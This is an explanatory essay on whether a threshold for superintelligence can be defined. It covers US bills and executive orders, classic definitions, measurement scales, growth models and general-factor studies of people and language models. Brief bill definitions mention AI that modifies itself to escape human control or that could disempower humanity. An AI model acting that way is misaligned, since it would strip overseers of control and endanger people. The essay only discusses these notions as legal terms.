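# Can a threshold for superintelligence be defined, if an AI is as intelligent as we make it?

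## The question and the terms it uses

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. The idea goes back at least to the early 1950s. Since 2025 the word has appeared in bills before the US Congress, and in September 2026 President Donald Trump made "super intelligence" the executive branch's official name for AI. People who discuss the subject tend to treat superintelligence as the highest of three levels on a single scale, which AI reaches after passing human level and then genius level.

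A building is as tall as its builders make it, and "taller than 100 metres" still has a clear meaning. Anyone with the right instrument can check the height and settle a disagreement about it, and a metre is the same length at any height. People also build AI systems, so one could say that an AI will be as intelligent as we make it. But "more intelligent than a genius" is a less clear threshold than "taller than 100 metres". There is no agreed instrument for measuring it, and no agreed way to rank a system that beats every mathematician at proofs but fails at an office errand. There is also no agreed way to compare the step from an ordinary person to a genius with the step from a genius to something more intelligent.

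The overshoot is how far beyond a threshold the first AI system to cross it lies. Buildings can overshoot a threshold too. The first tower in a city to pass 100 metres may be 101 metres tall or 300. Its height depends on how the city's builders work and how much taller they make each tower than the last, not on the definition of a metre.

### AGI and the two kinds of threshold

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as able as a person across most cognitive tasks. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* (2026) calls it "human-equivalent AI" and places it second of three levels, between single-task systems and superintelligence. Another Business Today explainer uses four levels, though it describes the scheme as "not really a standardised technical benchmark". Without an agreed threshold to test against, even people close to the technology hedge about whether a given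 system qualifies. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

A capability threshold is defined by what a system can do, whatever it is made of. A construction threshold is defined by how a system was built, most often by the amount of computation used to train it. For comparison, a city could restrict towers above 100 metres or towers containing more than a certain tonnage of steel. The two rules would cover many of the same towers. The steel rule has the advantage that an inspector can check it before the tower is up, but good engineers will in time build taller towers with less steel.

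Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put both kinds of line into one bill, the US Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which had not become law by February 2026. Their "advanced artificial intelligence system" is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a construction threshold. Their "artificial superintelligence" is a capability threshold with three conditions, and a system must meet all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

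- it can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments;
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly escape human control.

The bill's legal force comes almost entirely from its first threshold, 10²⁶ operations. A developer who deploys a system above it without joining a federal testing programme would pay at least $1 million a day. Officials would only have to study superintelligence and report on it to Congress. That division is sensible, since a prosecutor can count operations, while expert witnesses could argue for years about whether a system meets the standard of "most domains or tasks". The senators also seem to have recognised that counting operations has a weakness, since improvements in algorithmic efficiency let a developer get more capability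 from the same computation. They would require the programme's planners to allow for those improvements.

### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the first well-known definition of superintelligence in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Ord, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the modern definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Business Today quotes him as describing an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in "virtually all domains".

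"Surpass" and "exceeds" presuppose that, for any given activity, we can tell whether the machine or the person did better. "Far" and "greatly" presuppose that we can also tell by how much, because a machine can be ahead without being far ahead. Good's "any man however clever" assumes that people can be ranked by cleverness, or at least that each activity has a best human performer to beat. Bostrom's "humans" leaves open whether the machine has to outdo the average adult, the leading specialist in each field, or all of us working together. Good's "all" requires the machine to win at every activity, so nobody has to decide how much one activity counts against another. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows exceptions, which is more realistic, but someone then has to decide how to count domains and which failures are small enough to ignore.

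Good used his definition to argue that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. The first step of this argument requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, so it would work without the words "far" and "all" in his definition. How far the machine surpasses people does matter for how fast the explosion would go.

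Toby Ord's paper shows how. He takes A to be some measure of an AI system's cognitive capability and begins with a common model in which capability feeds its own growth:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here k is a constant and r sets how strongly existing capability speeds up further gains. If r equals 1, A grows exponentially. If r is greater than 1, A approaches infinity at a finite date. These claims depend on the sizes of the gaps between values of A, so they are only as sound as the scale used to measure it. Suppose r equals 1, and one researcher records each system's intelligence as A while another records it as the logarithm of A. Both rank the systems in the same order. But the logarithm of A grows at the constant rate k, so the second researcher sees linear growth where the first sees exponential growth in the same systems over the same period. Unless there is a reason to prefer one scale, there is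 no answer to which researcher is right.

Some modellers avoid the difficulty by letting A stand for computational efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a given quantity of computing power yields. Ord says this "sidesteps extremely thorny issues of how to measure intelligence", but he acknowledges that the result describes an explosion of labour and that the intelligence explosion still has to be modelled.

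### The word in American politics

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation that would permanently ban superintelligence, with prison as a penalty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, applies the term to systems with capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". AGI as commonly understood would meet this definition, because matching people is enough. If Brockman was right about Astra, which OpenAI released on the day of the announcement, that model may already have met it.

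Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) reports a different wording of the same bill's definition. When Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill on 23 September, they defined superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". A system that only matches people would fall under "match or exceed" but not under "exceeds". Both wordings omit Bostrom's "greatly", so a narrow lead would be enough, and neither specifies which humans are the standard. The sponsors added an alternative test that doesn't compare intelligence, under which a system also counts if it has the capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

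The bill also has a construction threshold. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI would apply to systems whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Hawley and Blumenthal figure. The gap between the two figures shows that legislators can define a threshold precisely and still not know where to set it.

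Trump had used the same word as a new name for AI. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and called for "super" in its place (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the change of name as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". Trump also promised in the speech to "only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams reported. The next day, two lawmakers unveiled a bill to outlaw superintelligence, by which they meant something different.

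A week after the speech, Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, contains an interim definition, although Business Today reported that the administration had yet to define the term. Under that definition, "Super Intelligence" has the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. As Business Today paraphrases that section, it covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. A spam filter plausibly qualifies. The definition sets no threshold, so the label doesn't indicate how capable an agency's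 software is.

The order's statement of purpose does make an odd comparison. It states that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term artificial intelligence first came into use. This measures them against what people expected some seventy years ago rather than what people can do.

The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition that reflects the capabilities the order praises. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), pointed out that the order does not require the White House to publish the proposal, and that only Congress can change the definition in the statute. On 28 November 2026, when the 60 days ran out, Trump announced on social media that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, according to the Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*. International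 Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat* (2026) noted that he did not explain who would have to use it or how. No proposed definition had appeared in news coverage by early December, so the interim one remains in force.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could look at all this and conclude that the lawmakers were bound to struggle, because there is nothing there to define. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

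1. A threshold needs a scale.
2. Intelligence has no single scale.
3. An AI's builders set its level, so no level is natural.

Therefore nobody can define a threshold for superintelligence, and nothing follows about how capable the first system past it would be.

Intelligence plausibly has no single scale. Bostrom distinguishes three ways for an intellect to be super, which *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, describes as speed (doing what a person does, only faster), collective organisation (many smaller intellects working together) and quality (doing intellectual work that people in practice cannot do). The notes compare these to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel would be only a little faster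 than one. For quality, it is "not obvious how to multiply qualitative intelligence by a particular factor". The notes add that a quality superintelligence need not be better or faster at the things humans can already do, which means it could fail to meet Good's definition.

However, the claim that a threshold needs a scale may hold for "far surpass" but not for plain "exceeds". A fairground operator can use a wooden post to sort children into those tall enough for a ride and those too short without knowing the post's height in centimetres, because he only needs to rank heights and mark a cutoff. The lack of a single scale also matters less if a system is better than every person at every task, since it comes out ahead however we weight the tasks. The weighting matters when a system is far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

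The fact that builders make an AI as intelligent as it is gives even less reason to think a threshold can't be defined. The law uses thresholds such as 100 metres and a person's eighteenth birthday, though nothing in nature changes at either. Builders do matter to the sceptic's other conclusion, about the first system past the threshold, because how much they improve each system over the last helps determine how intelligent that first system is. Even there, much depends on whether "make" means that builders choose a system's level of intelligence or only that they cause it.

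Different bodies of work test the different steps. Measurement theory addresses whether a threshold needs a scale (premise 1), and the hard case is the supposed distances from ordinary person to genius to superhuman system. Whether intelligence has a single scale (premise 2) is partly a question of evidence. It depends on the general factor, the statistical tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, and on whether AI models show anything similar. It also depends on formal definitions of intelligence meant for any agent, and on recent attempts to place people and models on shared scales. What builders set, and in what sense (premise 3), depends on how we read "as intelligent as we make it". The first half of the conclusion fails if someone can draw a defensible line without a single number, and the second half fails if the way developers build AI limits the overshoot.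 Measurement theory has to come first, because we cannot tell whether intelligence lacks a scale until we know what a scale must provide.

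## What kind of scale would give gaps in intelligence a size

The fairground operator can't use his wooden post to measure how much taller than the mark a child is, because that requires a unit as well as an order. Measurement theory studies what must be true of a property before numbers can represent it, and distinguishes claims that need only an order from those that need more.

### From partial orders to ratio scales

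A partial order ranks some pairs of things and leaves others unranked. One example is dominance, where one AI system ranks above another if it is at least as good at every task considered and better at some. If system A is better at proofs and system B is better at office errands, neither dominates, so they are unranked.

A single ranking has to settle every such pair. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, gives the exact conditions. For any levels a, b and c of a property, a simple order requires that:

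- if a > b and b > c, then a > c (transitivity);
- if a > b, then b is not greater than a (asymmetry);
- if a and b differ, then either a > b or b > a (connectedness).

Dominance is transitive and asymmetric but not connected, so it leaves some pairs of AI systems unranked. Ranking all systems in a single order requires an added rule for weighing skill at proofs against skill at errands.

The psychologist S. S. Stevens gave the standard account of what numbers can add to a ranking. A 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and ended about as divided as it began. One member held that such measurements were meaningless until somebody explained what it means to add two sensations together. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds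 of measurement, which differ in how far we could change the numbers and still have them serve their purpose. On his weakest scale, the nominal, numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts. The other three scales carry progressively more information.

| Scale | Changes to the numbers that lose nothing | Example | A statement the scale supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals | Corundum is harder than topaz |
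| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | The rise from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the rise from 30 °C to 40 °C |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length | This tower is twice as tall as that one |

A statement describes the property itself, rather than our choice of numbers, only if it stays true under every change that the scale permits. For example, we can't say that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same two temperatures are 68 °F and 50 °F, and 68 is not twice 50. The comparison of rises in the table stays true, because in Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees.

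Gaps on an ordinal scale can't be compared either. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which, with topaz at 8, corundum at 9 and diamond at 10. According to the newsletter Notes from the Circus, corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum. The two steps look equal only because the ranks are consecutive numbers.

A threshold, by contrast, requires only that things can be put in order. "Harder than topaz" picks out the same minerals whether we give topaz the number 8 or 800. So the sceptic's first premise is too strong if "scale" means a scale with units.

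"Far harder than topaz" is different because it makes a claim about the size of a gap, which requires at least an interval scale. Good's "far surpass" and Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" make the same kind of claim. We could try to avoid measuring the gap by naming a higher reference point, just as we could ask for a mineral harder than corundum instead of one harder than topaz. But we have no familiar example to mark a line far above the best human performance.

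Mistaking ranks for units can do practical harm. School systems often judge teachers by how much their pupils' test scores rise. Ballou (2009), in *Test Scaling and Value-Added Measurement*, explains that this method requires a rise from 15 to 20 points to represent the same gain as a rise from 25 to 30. If it doesn't, arbitrary scoring decisions can determine which group of pupils appears to have learned more.

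Some statisticians criticize Stevens's scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to software that uses it to decide which statistical methods people should apply. Someone who shares that objection can still ask whether any claim about intelligence would hold if we assigned the numbers differently.

### Elo points and IQ points

Chess has a better measure of skill than most mental activities, since players meet and one of them usually wins. The Bradley-Terry model gives each player a positive strength, s, and predicts results from the ratio of strengths. Leaving draws aside, the chance that player A beats player B is:

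P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Ord points out that Elo ratings, the usual ratings for chess players and programs, are the logarithm of this strength, with constants chosen to match an older rating system. A tenfold increase in strength adds 400 points.

Suppose Ana has a strength of 1, Ben 100 and Chloe 1,000. With Ana's Elo rating set at 0, Ben's is 800 and Chloe's is 1,200. The gap between Ana and Ben is twice the gap between Ben and Chloe in Elo points, but only about a ninth of it in strength (99 against 900). Both scales put the players in the same order and predict that Ben will win 100 games out of 101 against Ana and that Chloe will win 10 out of 11 against Ben, so no tournament could show which scale gives the true distances.

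A given Elo gap means the same odds anywhere on the scale. A lead of 400 points always gives odds of ten to one, whereas a lead of 99 in strength is overwhelming against Ana and trivial against Chloe. This is a good reason to use Elo for predicting games, but it doesn't show that Ben is further above Ana in chess skill than Chloe is above Ben, unless we decide that "further above" just means "at longer odds".

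The choice of scale affects how people describe progress in AI. According to Ord, some papers contrast chess with other fields because chess programs have improved only linearly. That is roughly true of their Elo ratings, but over the same period their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

IQ points come from a different source. Test makers compare a person's result with those of a reference population and convert the person's rank into a number:

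IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the average on a bell curve. An IQ of 115 puts someone ahead of about 84% of the population, and 130 puts them ahead of about 98%. The scale has no zero, so Notes from the Circus is right that a person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice the intelligence of a person with an IQ of 70. Going from 100 to 115 takes a person past 34% of the population, while going from 130 to 145 takes them past only about 2%. The formula makes both gaps 15 points, but that doesn't show that they are equal gaps in intelligence.

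The highest-ranked person among 8 billion would have a z of about 6.3, which is an IQ of 195. An IQ of 300 would need a z of 13.3, which corresponds to about one person in 10⁴⁰. We would have to search some 10³⁰ copies of today's world population to expect to find one. An IQ of 300 therefore describes no one, and it can't measure a machine either, because a machine's IQ would be its place in the human ranking. An AI system that outscored all but one person in a million would have an IQ of about 171. If it outscored everybody, we could say only that its IQ was above 195, and the same would be true of a second system that far outperformed it.

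A recent attempt to put AI on human-based scales has the same limit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) sets a question's difficulty by how rare success would be in the whole world population. If p is the share of people who would succeed, the level is −log(p). In base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The paper describes these as ratio scales in Stevens's sense, and the zero does have a clear meaning, since it marks questions that everyone gets right. But the equal steps come from taking a logarithm, so they are equal steps in rarity. With 8 billion people, the base-10 scale also ends just below level 10, where only one person succeeds.

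### Runaway growth on different measures

The chess players' problem applies to AI systems in general. As Ord observes, few people notice that even a complete and agreed ranking of the systems would not determine which numbers to assign them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes a claim that depends on those numbers. Notes from the Circus quotes him as saying that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". On that scale, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, which seems to imply steeply diminishing returns. If we instead defined intelligence as the exponential of his measure, models would rank in the same order, but intelligence would rise in direct proportion to resources.

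Some claims about growth do survive a change from a measure to its logarithm. The most important is the claim that growth is running away, in the strict sense that it would reach infinity at a finite date if nothing stopped it. Ord writes the growth rate of a capability measure A as some function f(A). The time A takes to climb from its starting value A₀ to infinity is then:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

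If this integral is finite, growth runs away. For example, dA/dt = A² has the solution A = 1/(t* − t), which reaches infinity at time t*. The logarithm of A, which we can call B, obeys a different equation, dB/dt = eᴮ, with the solution B = −log(t* − t). B rises much more slowly but also reaches infinity at t*. Whenever a quantity passes every finite level, so does its logarithm, so two researchers who use A and B will agree on whether growth is running away.

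A claim that AI progress has become "super-exponential" could be true of a measure but not of its logarithm. For example, if dA/dt = A log A, then A grows as a double exponential, which eventually overtakes every exponential, while log A grows only exponentially.

Ord shows that measures agree about runaway growth if they are what he calls similar, meaning that if either grows without bound, the other does too. But some measures rank systems identically without being similar. One example is reliability and the average time a system works before making a mistake. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails about once in 1,000. As reliability approaches 100%, the time between failures goes to infinity. A researcher who plots that time would see an explosion, while one who plots reliability would see a system that has all but stopped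 making mistakes on a certain set of tasks.

Ord compares this to a problem in physics. An early description of black holes contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. The evaluation group METR rates AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete. Ord warns that this measure behaves somewhat like a time between failures. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still lack abilities that the test doesn't cover.

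A claim that intelligence will run away requires a scale with more information than a ranking but less than an interval scale. A ranking is not enough because reliability and time between failures rank systems in the same order but give opposite answers about whether intelligence runs away. An interval scale is not necessary because the claim still holds after taking logarithms, which changes the relative sizes of gaps.

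### Do mental tests reach an interval scale?

Psychologists have been testing human intelligence for more than a century, so they are the people most likely to have an interval scale for it. Stevens wrote that intelligence is "usefully assessed on ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". Whether these attempts succeed is still in dispute.

Joel Michell, a psychologist at the University of Sydney, has long argued that nobody has shown that mental abilities are quantitative. In his sense, an attribute is quantitative only if its levels add up as well as having an order, as lengths of 60 and 40 metres make up a length of 100 metres. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he distinguishes showing that an attribute is quantitative from building a procedure to measure it, and argues that psychologists went straight to building procedures.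 In a 2008 paper, he calls the field of mental testing "pathological" because its members assume that abilities are quantitative, never seriously test the assumption and don't notice that they are making it.

We can't measure abilities by laying them end to end, as we can with lengths. Conjoint measurement, a theory that Duncan Luce and John Tukey published in 1964, offers an indirect test of whether gaps in ability have sizes. Suppose a person's chance of answering a question correctly rises with the sum of the person's ability and the question's easiness. An abler person will then do better on any given question, but we can predict that just from knowing who is abler. Michell shows that the informative cases compare an abler person on a harder question with a less able person on an easier one. Knowing who is abler and which question is harder isn't enough to predict who is more likely to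 succeed, because that depends on whether the gap in ability is bigger than the gap in difficulty.

Comparisons like this have to fit together. Let three people have abilities a, b and c, and let three questions have easiness x, y and z. Suppose the tests show that:

- the person with ability a does at least as well on question y as the person with ability b does on question x, so a + y ≥ b + x;
- the person with ability b does at least as well on question z as the person with ability c does on question y, so b + z ≥ c + y.

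Adding the two lines and cancelling b and y gives a + z ≥ c + x. The person with ability a must therefore do at least as well on question z as the person with ability c does on question x. This condition is called double cancellation. If the results violate it, they can't be explained by adding a number for each person's ability to a number for each question's easiness. Larger sets of people and questions must meet further conditions, and Michell wrote in 2008 that researchers had worked out the necessary tests for only the simplest of them.

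The main defence of mental testing rests on item response models, which estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions together from which questions each person answered correctly. The simplest, by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, makes the chance of a correct answer depend on ability minus difficulty, just as the chance of winning a chess game depends on a player's Elo rating minus the opponent's. As with Elo, we can rewrite the model with ratios instead of differences without changing any prediction.

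Rasch illustrated this choice of scale with cubes. Cubes with sides of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres have volumes of 1, 8 and 27 cubic centimetres. Both measures put the cubes in the same order, but the gaps between them are equal in side length and very unequal in volume. Even if ability were proved to be quantitative, we might still have to make a similar choice.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh responded to an earlier version of Michell's charge in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004). They argued that the Rasch model is a form of conjoint measurement, with probabilities added to allow for error. Researchers routinely test such models against data and often reject them. These tests can't isolate the assumption that ability is quantitative, because they also test other assumptions, such as that a single ability accounts for the answers. But scientists in every field test hypotheses in combination.

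They also thought Michell's standard was too strict. A badly written question might lead clever people to look for a more complicated answer than the tester wanted. That question could then be harder than another for clever people but easier than the other for everyone else, which breaks the additive pattern. The badly written question could still be informative about a person's intelligence.

Michell insisted in his reply, *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004), that his complaint was about psychometricians rather than their models. In the 2008 paper he added that a good fit proves little, because test makers usually throw out the questions that fit badly. He argued that with enough effort they could assemble a test to fit any model.

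Michell argues that without error, the Rasch model could only rank people and questions, because it calculates the distances between them from how often people slip. Without distractions or lucky guesses, people would correctly answer every question within their ability and none beyond it. In most sciences, removing error makes a measurement more precise, so Michell compares this loss to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze and loses them when the haze clears. The same would happen in chess if the stronger player won every game. We would know that Chloe was better than Ben and Ben better than Ana, but we couldn't calculate the Elo gaps between them.

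A defender can answer that the slips are part of the ability. How often Ben loses to Chloe is a fact about their chess, and it would be odd to call it noise. I think this answer works, but only by making the scale a measure of the odds of success, so that equal gaps mean equal odds. The psychometrician Susan Embretson holds a similar view. Michell reports that she accepts that these attributes have "no natural metric" and defends the Rasch model because its intervals mean the same thing across the scale, in terms of the likelihood of solving questions.

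The defenders have also narrowed their claim. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) accepts that fitting a Rasch model does not automatically yield a conjoint measurement scale, but maintains that it could in principle. A commentary on Michell's work, *In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, argues that any test will fail the cancellation conditions once the data set is large enough, because no behaviour depends on exactly one trait. If so, it is more useful to ask how closely the data meet the conditions. Researchers such as Domingue (2014), in *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, have developed statistical checks that allow for error in the answers. Few people run these checks, and the preprint *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* describes interval scales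 in educational and psychological research as frequently assumed and rarely verified.

Optimists point to the history of temperature. Medieval followers of Aristotle denied that heat could be a quantity, because putting two warm bodies together does not make a hotter one, whereas putting two rods end to end makes a longer one. Larroulet Philippi, in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?*, describes how scientists overcame this objection without a single decisive test. Over centuries, they shielded their instruments from disturbances such as air pressure, connected temperature to other quantities, and found that their predictions were approximately right. Michell answers that success with temperature does not show that every attribute with degrees is quantitative. Larroulet Philippi concludes that Michell has given the optimists no good reason to give up, but that the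 optimists bear the burden of proof.

Michell granted that theories such as Jean Piaget's account of child development can explain why one question is harder than another, but he knew of none that could explain what would make a question demand exactly twice as much ability. Until someone has such a theory, anyone who claims that one AI system is twice as far above us as another should say what they are counting, whether that is odds of winning, hours of work or the number of people who could do the same.

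## The general factor in people and in AI models

Psychologists still argue about whether mental tests measure a quantity, but they broadly agree that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, reported this pattern in 1904. It is the best evidence against the sceptic's second premise, that intelligence has no single scale, because if all mental abilities are correlated, one number might describe them well enough.

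### How to find a general factor

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation (picturing an object from another side). The correlation between two tests shows how closely their scores go together. It is 1 if they match perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed. A correlation matrix lists the correlations between all pairs of tests. In this invented example every pair correlates at 0.5:

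| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rotation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The next step is to find the single combined score that captures as much of the variation between people as possible, which statisticians call the first principal component. If we rescale each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, the total variance is 3. The component is a weighted sum of the three scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Here the best weights are equal, and the combined score has a variance of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, which is two thirds of the total.

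This percentage depends on the number of tests as well as on how closely they correlate. For k tests that all correlate at r:

share = r + (1 − r)/k

With 12 tests instead of three, the same correlation of 0.5 gives 54%. Three unrelated tests would still give 33%, because the first component always accounts for at least an equal share of the variance. A high percentage from a few tests is therefore weak evidence of a general factor by itself.

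The result also depends on the method. Factor analysis, a close relative of this procedure, models only what the tests have in common and sets aside whatever is peculiar to each. In our example, a single factor would account for 50% of the variance rather than 67%. Real tests give similar results. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) report average correlations of about 0.45 to 0.5 between human mental tests, and a general factor that usually accounts for 35 to 50% of the variance. Psychologists call this factor g.

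### A fact about populations

The general factor, g, describes how people differ from one another, not an amount of something inside one mind. If everyone in the sample gained 20 points on every test, they would all be more able, but the correlations between tests would stay the same. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no general factor, however clever they all were.

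Gignac and Szodorai note that Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of g, thought it was a misunderstanding to call g a psychological process. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered basic facts about memory by testing only himself, but nobody could discover g by testing one person. Researchers can still look for something similar within individuals. In one study, 101 people took nine tests on 100 occasions over six months. When a person's working memory was better than usual, their memory for recently learned material tended to be better too, but abilities were less closely linked within individuals than between them.

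Gignac and Szodorai use the same idea to redefine artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define human intelligence as a person's "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" through perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity in an artificial system that uses computational algorithms. They then define AGI as whatever produces the shared variation in AI systems' results across a wide range of tests. Researchers have found general factors in dogs, deer and orangutans, so a population of quite weak AI systems could also have one. On this definition, AGI is not a level that a system reaches on the way to superintelligence.

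The word "novel" excludes skills that come from practising the test. After practising for about 250 hours, two college students could recall strings of 68 and 82 digits, while a typical adult manages about seven. Such practice does little for other abilities, and in another experiment people who trained on digits didn't even improve at recalling letters. Gignac and Szodorai call such results achievement or expertise. In 2024 they thought that most of what AI systems had shown was achievement, because developers often train them on questions similar or identical to those in the tests.

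The two students also show how a correlation can stop being informative. A longer digit span is a sign of better reasoning among people who haven't practised, but after practice it may be a sign only of the practice. A phone can store millions of digits, and we can't infer from this how well it reasons.

### Why the scores go together

Spearman thought the tests correlated because they all drew on a common cause, which he described as mental energy. Later researchers suggested that this cause was the speed or efficiency of the brain.

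Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that the correlations could arise without a common cause. Suppose a mind has 100 independent elements, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Any two tests will share about 25 elements, half of what each draws on, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Three such tests would produce the matrix above, even though no single element is used in all mental tasks.

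A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another grow. For example, a large vocabulary helps a child learn from arithmetic lessons, and being good at arithmetic helps the child follow harder books. As a result, abilities that start out unrelated become correlated. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) points out that people who hold Thomson's view or the mutualist one can accept g as a statistical summary while denying that it causes anything.

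All three explanations fit the same human scores, but they have different implications for machines. If abilities have a common cause, an engineer who found and strengthened it would improve all of them together, and a single scale might extend well past human level. If Thomson was right, an engineer could add elements that help only with arithmetic.

In his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused intelligence researchers of reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing. He argued that they had summarised some correlations and then talked about the summary as if it were a substance in the head. He also pointed out that researchers can choose different axes and replace the general factor with separate factors for verbal, spatial and other abilities, which fit the same scores equally well.

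Defenders of g can reply that it doesn't have to be a real entity to be a good summary. Krakauer cites evidence that general factors from independently designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another, and that g predicts educational attainment, job performance and health. Dividing intelligence into separate factors doesn't eliminate g either, because broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge correlate at about 0.6, which produces a higher-level general factor.

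This is a good defence of g as a summary of human differences. A cost-of-living index is useful in the same way, although it summarises many prices and is not the price of any one thing. But an index based on what British households buy may be a poor guide to the cost of living in a country where people buy different things, and g may likewise be a poor guide to minds that differ from ours.

### Factor studies of language models

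Researchers can look for a general factor among AI models by treating the models as the test-takers and benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI, as the tests. An early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension (33% of the variance), reasoning (31%) and language modelling (17%). The factors had an average correlation of 0.39 with one another, which Gignac and Szodorai took as a hint of a general factor behind them.

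Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They started with results for 3,862 models from a public repository and narrowed the list to 591 because many were slight variants of one another. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a weaker second factor covered knowledge and reading.

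That is a stronger general factor than people show. Ilić and Gignac suggest that part of the reason is reliability, since a model doesn't get tired or lose concentration and can answer thousands of questions. Across only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, which is still above the human figure. Because their tests covered a narrower range than a full human intelligence test and included nothing spatial, they called their factor "artificial general ability" and avoided the word "intelligence".

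These studies examined models now several generations old. Newer work has found the same pattern in later models, though with very different percentages. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The paper uses this result partly to criticize the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

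In 2025, the research group Epoch AI analysed more varied benchmarks, including vision, computer use and research-level mathematics, and found a weaker general dimension. According to its paper *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for about half the variance, and every benchmark listed as contributing substantially to that component had a positive weight. Epoch AI based the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model, on this pattern.

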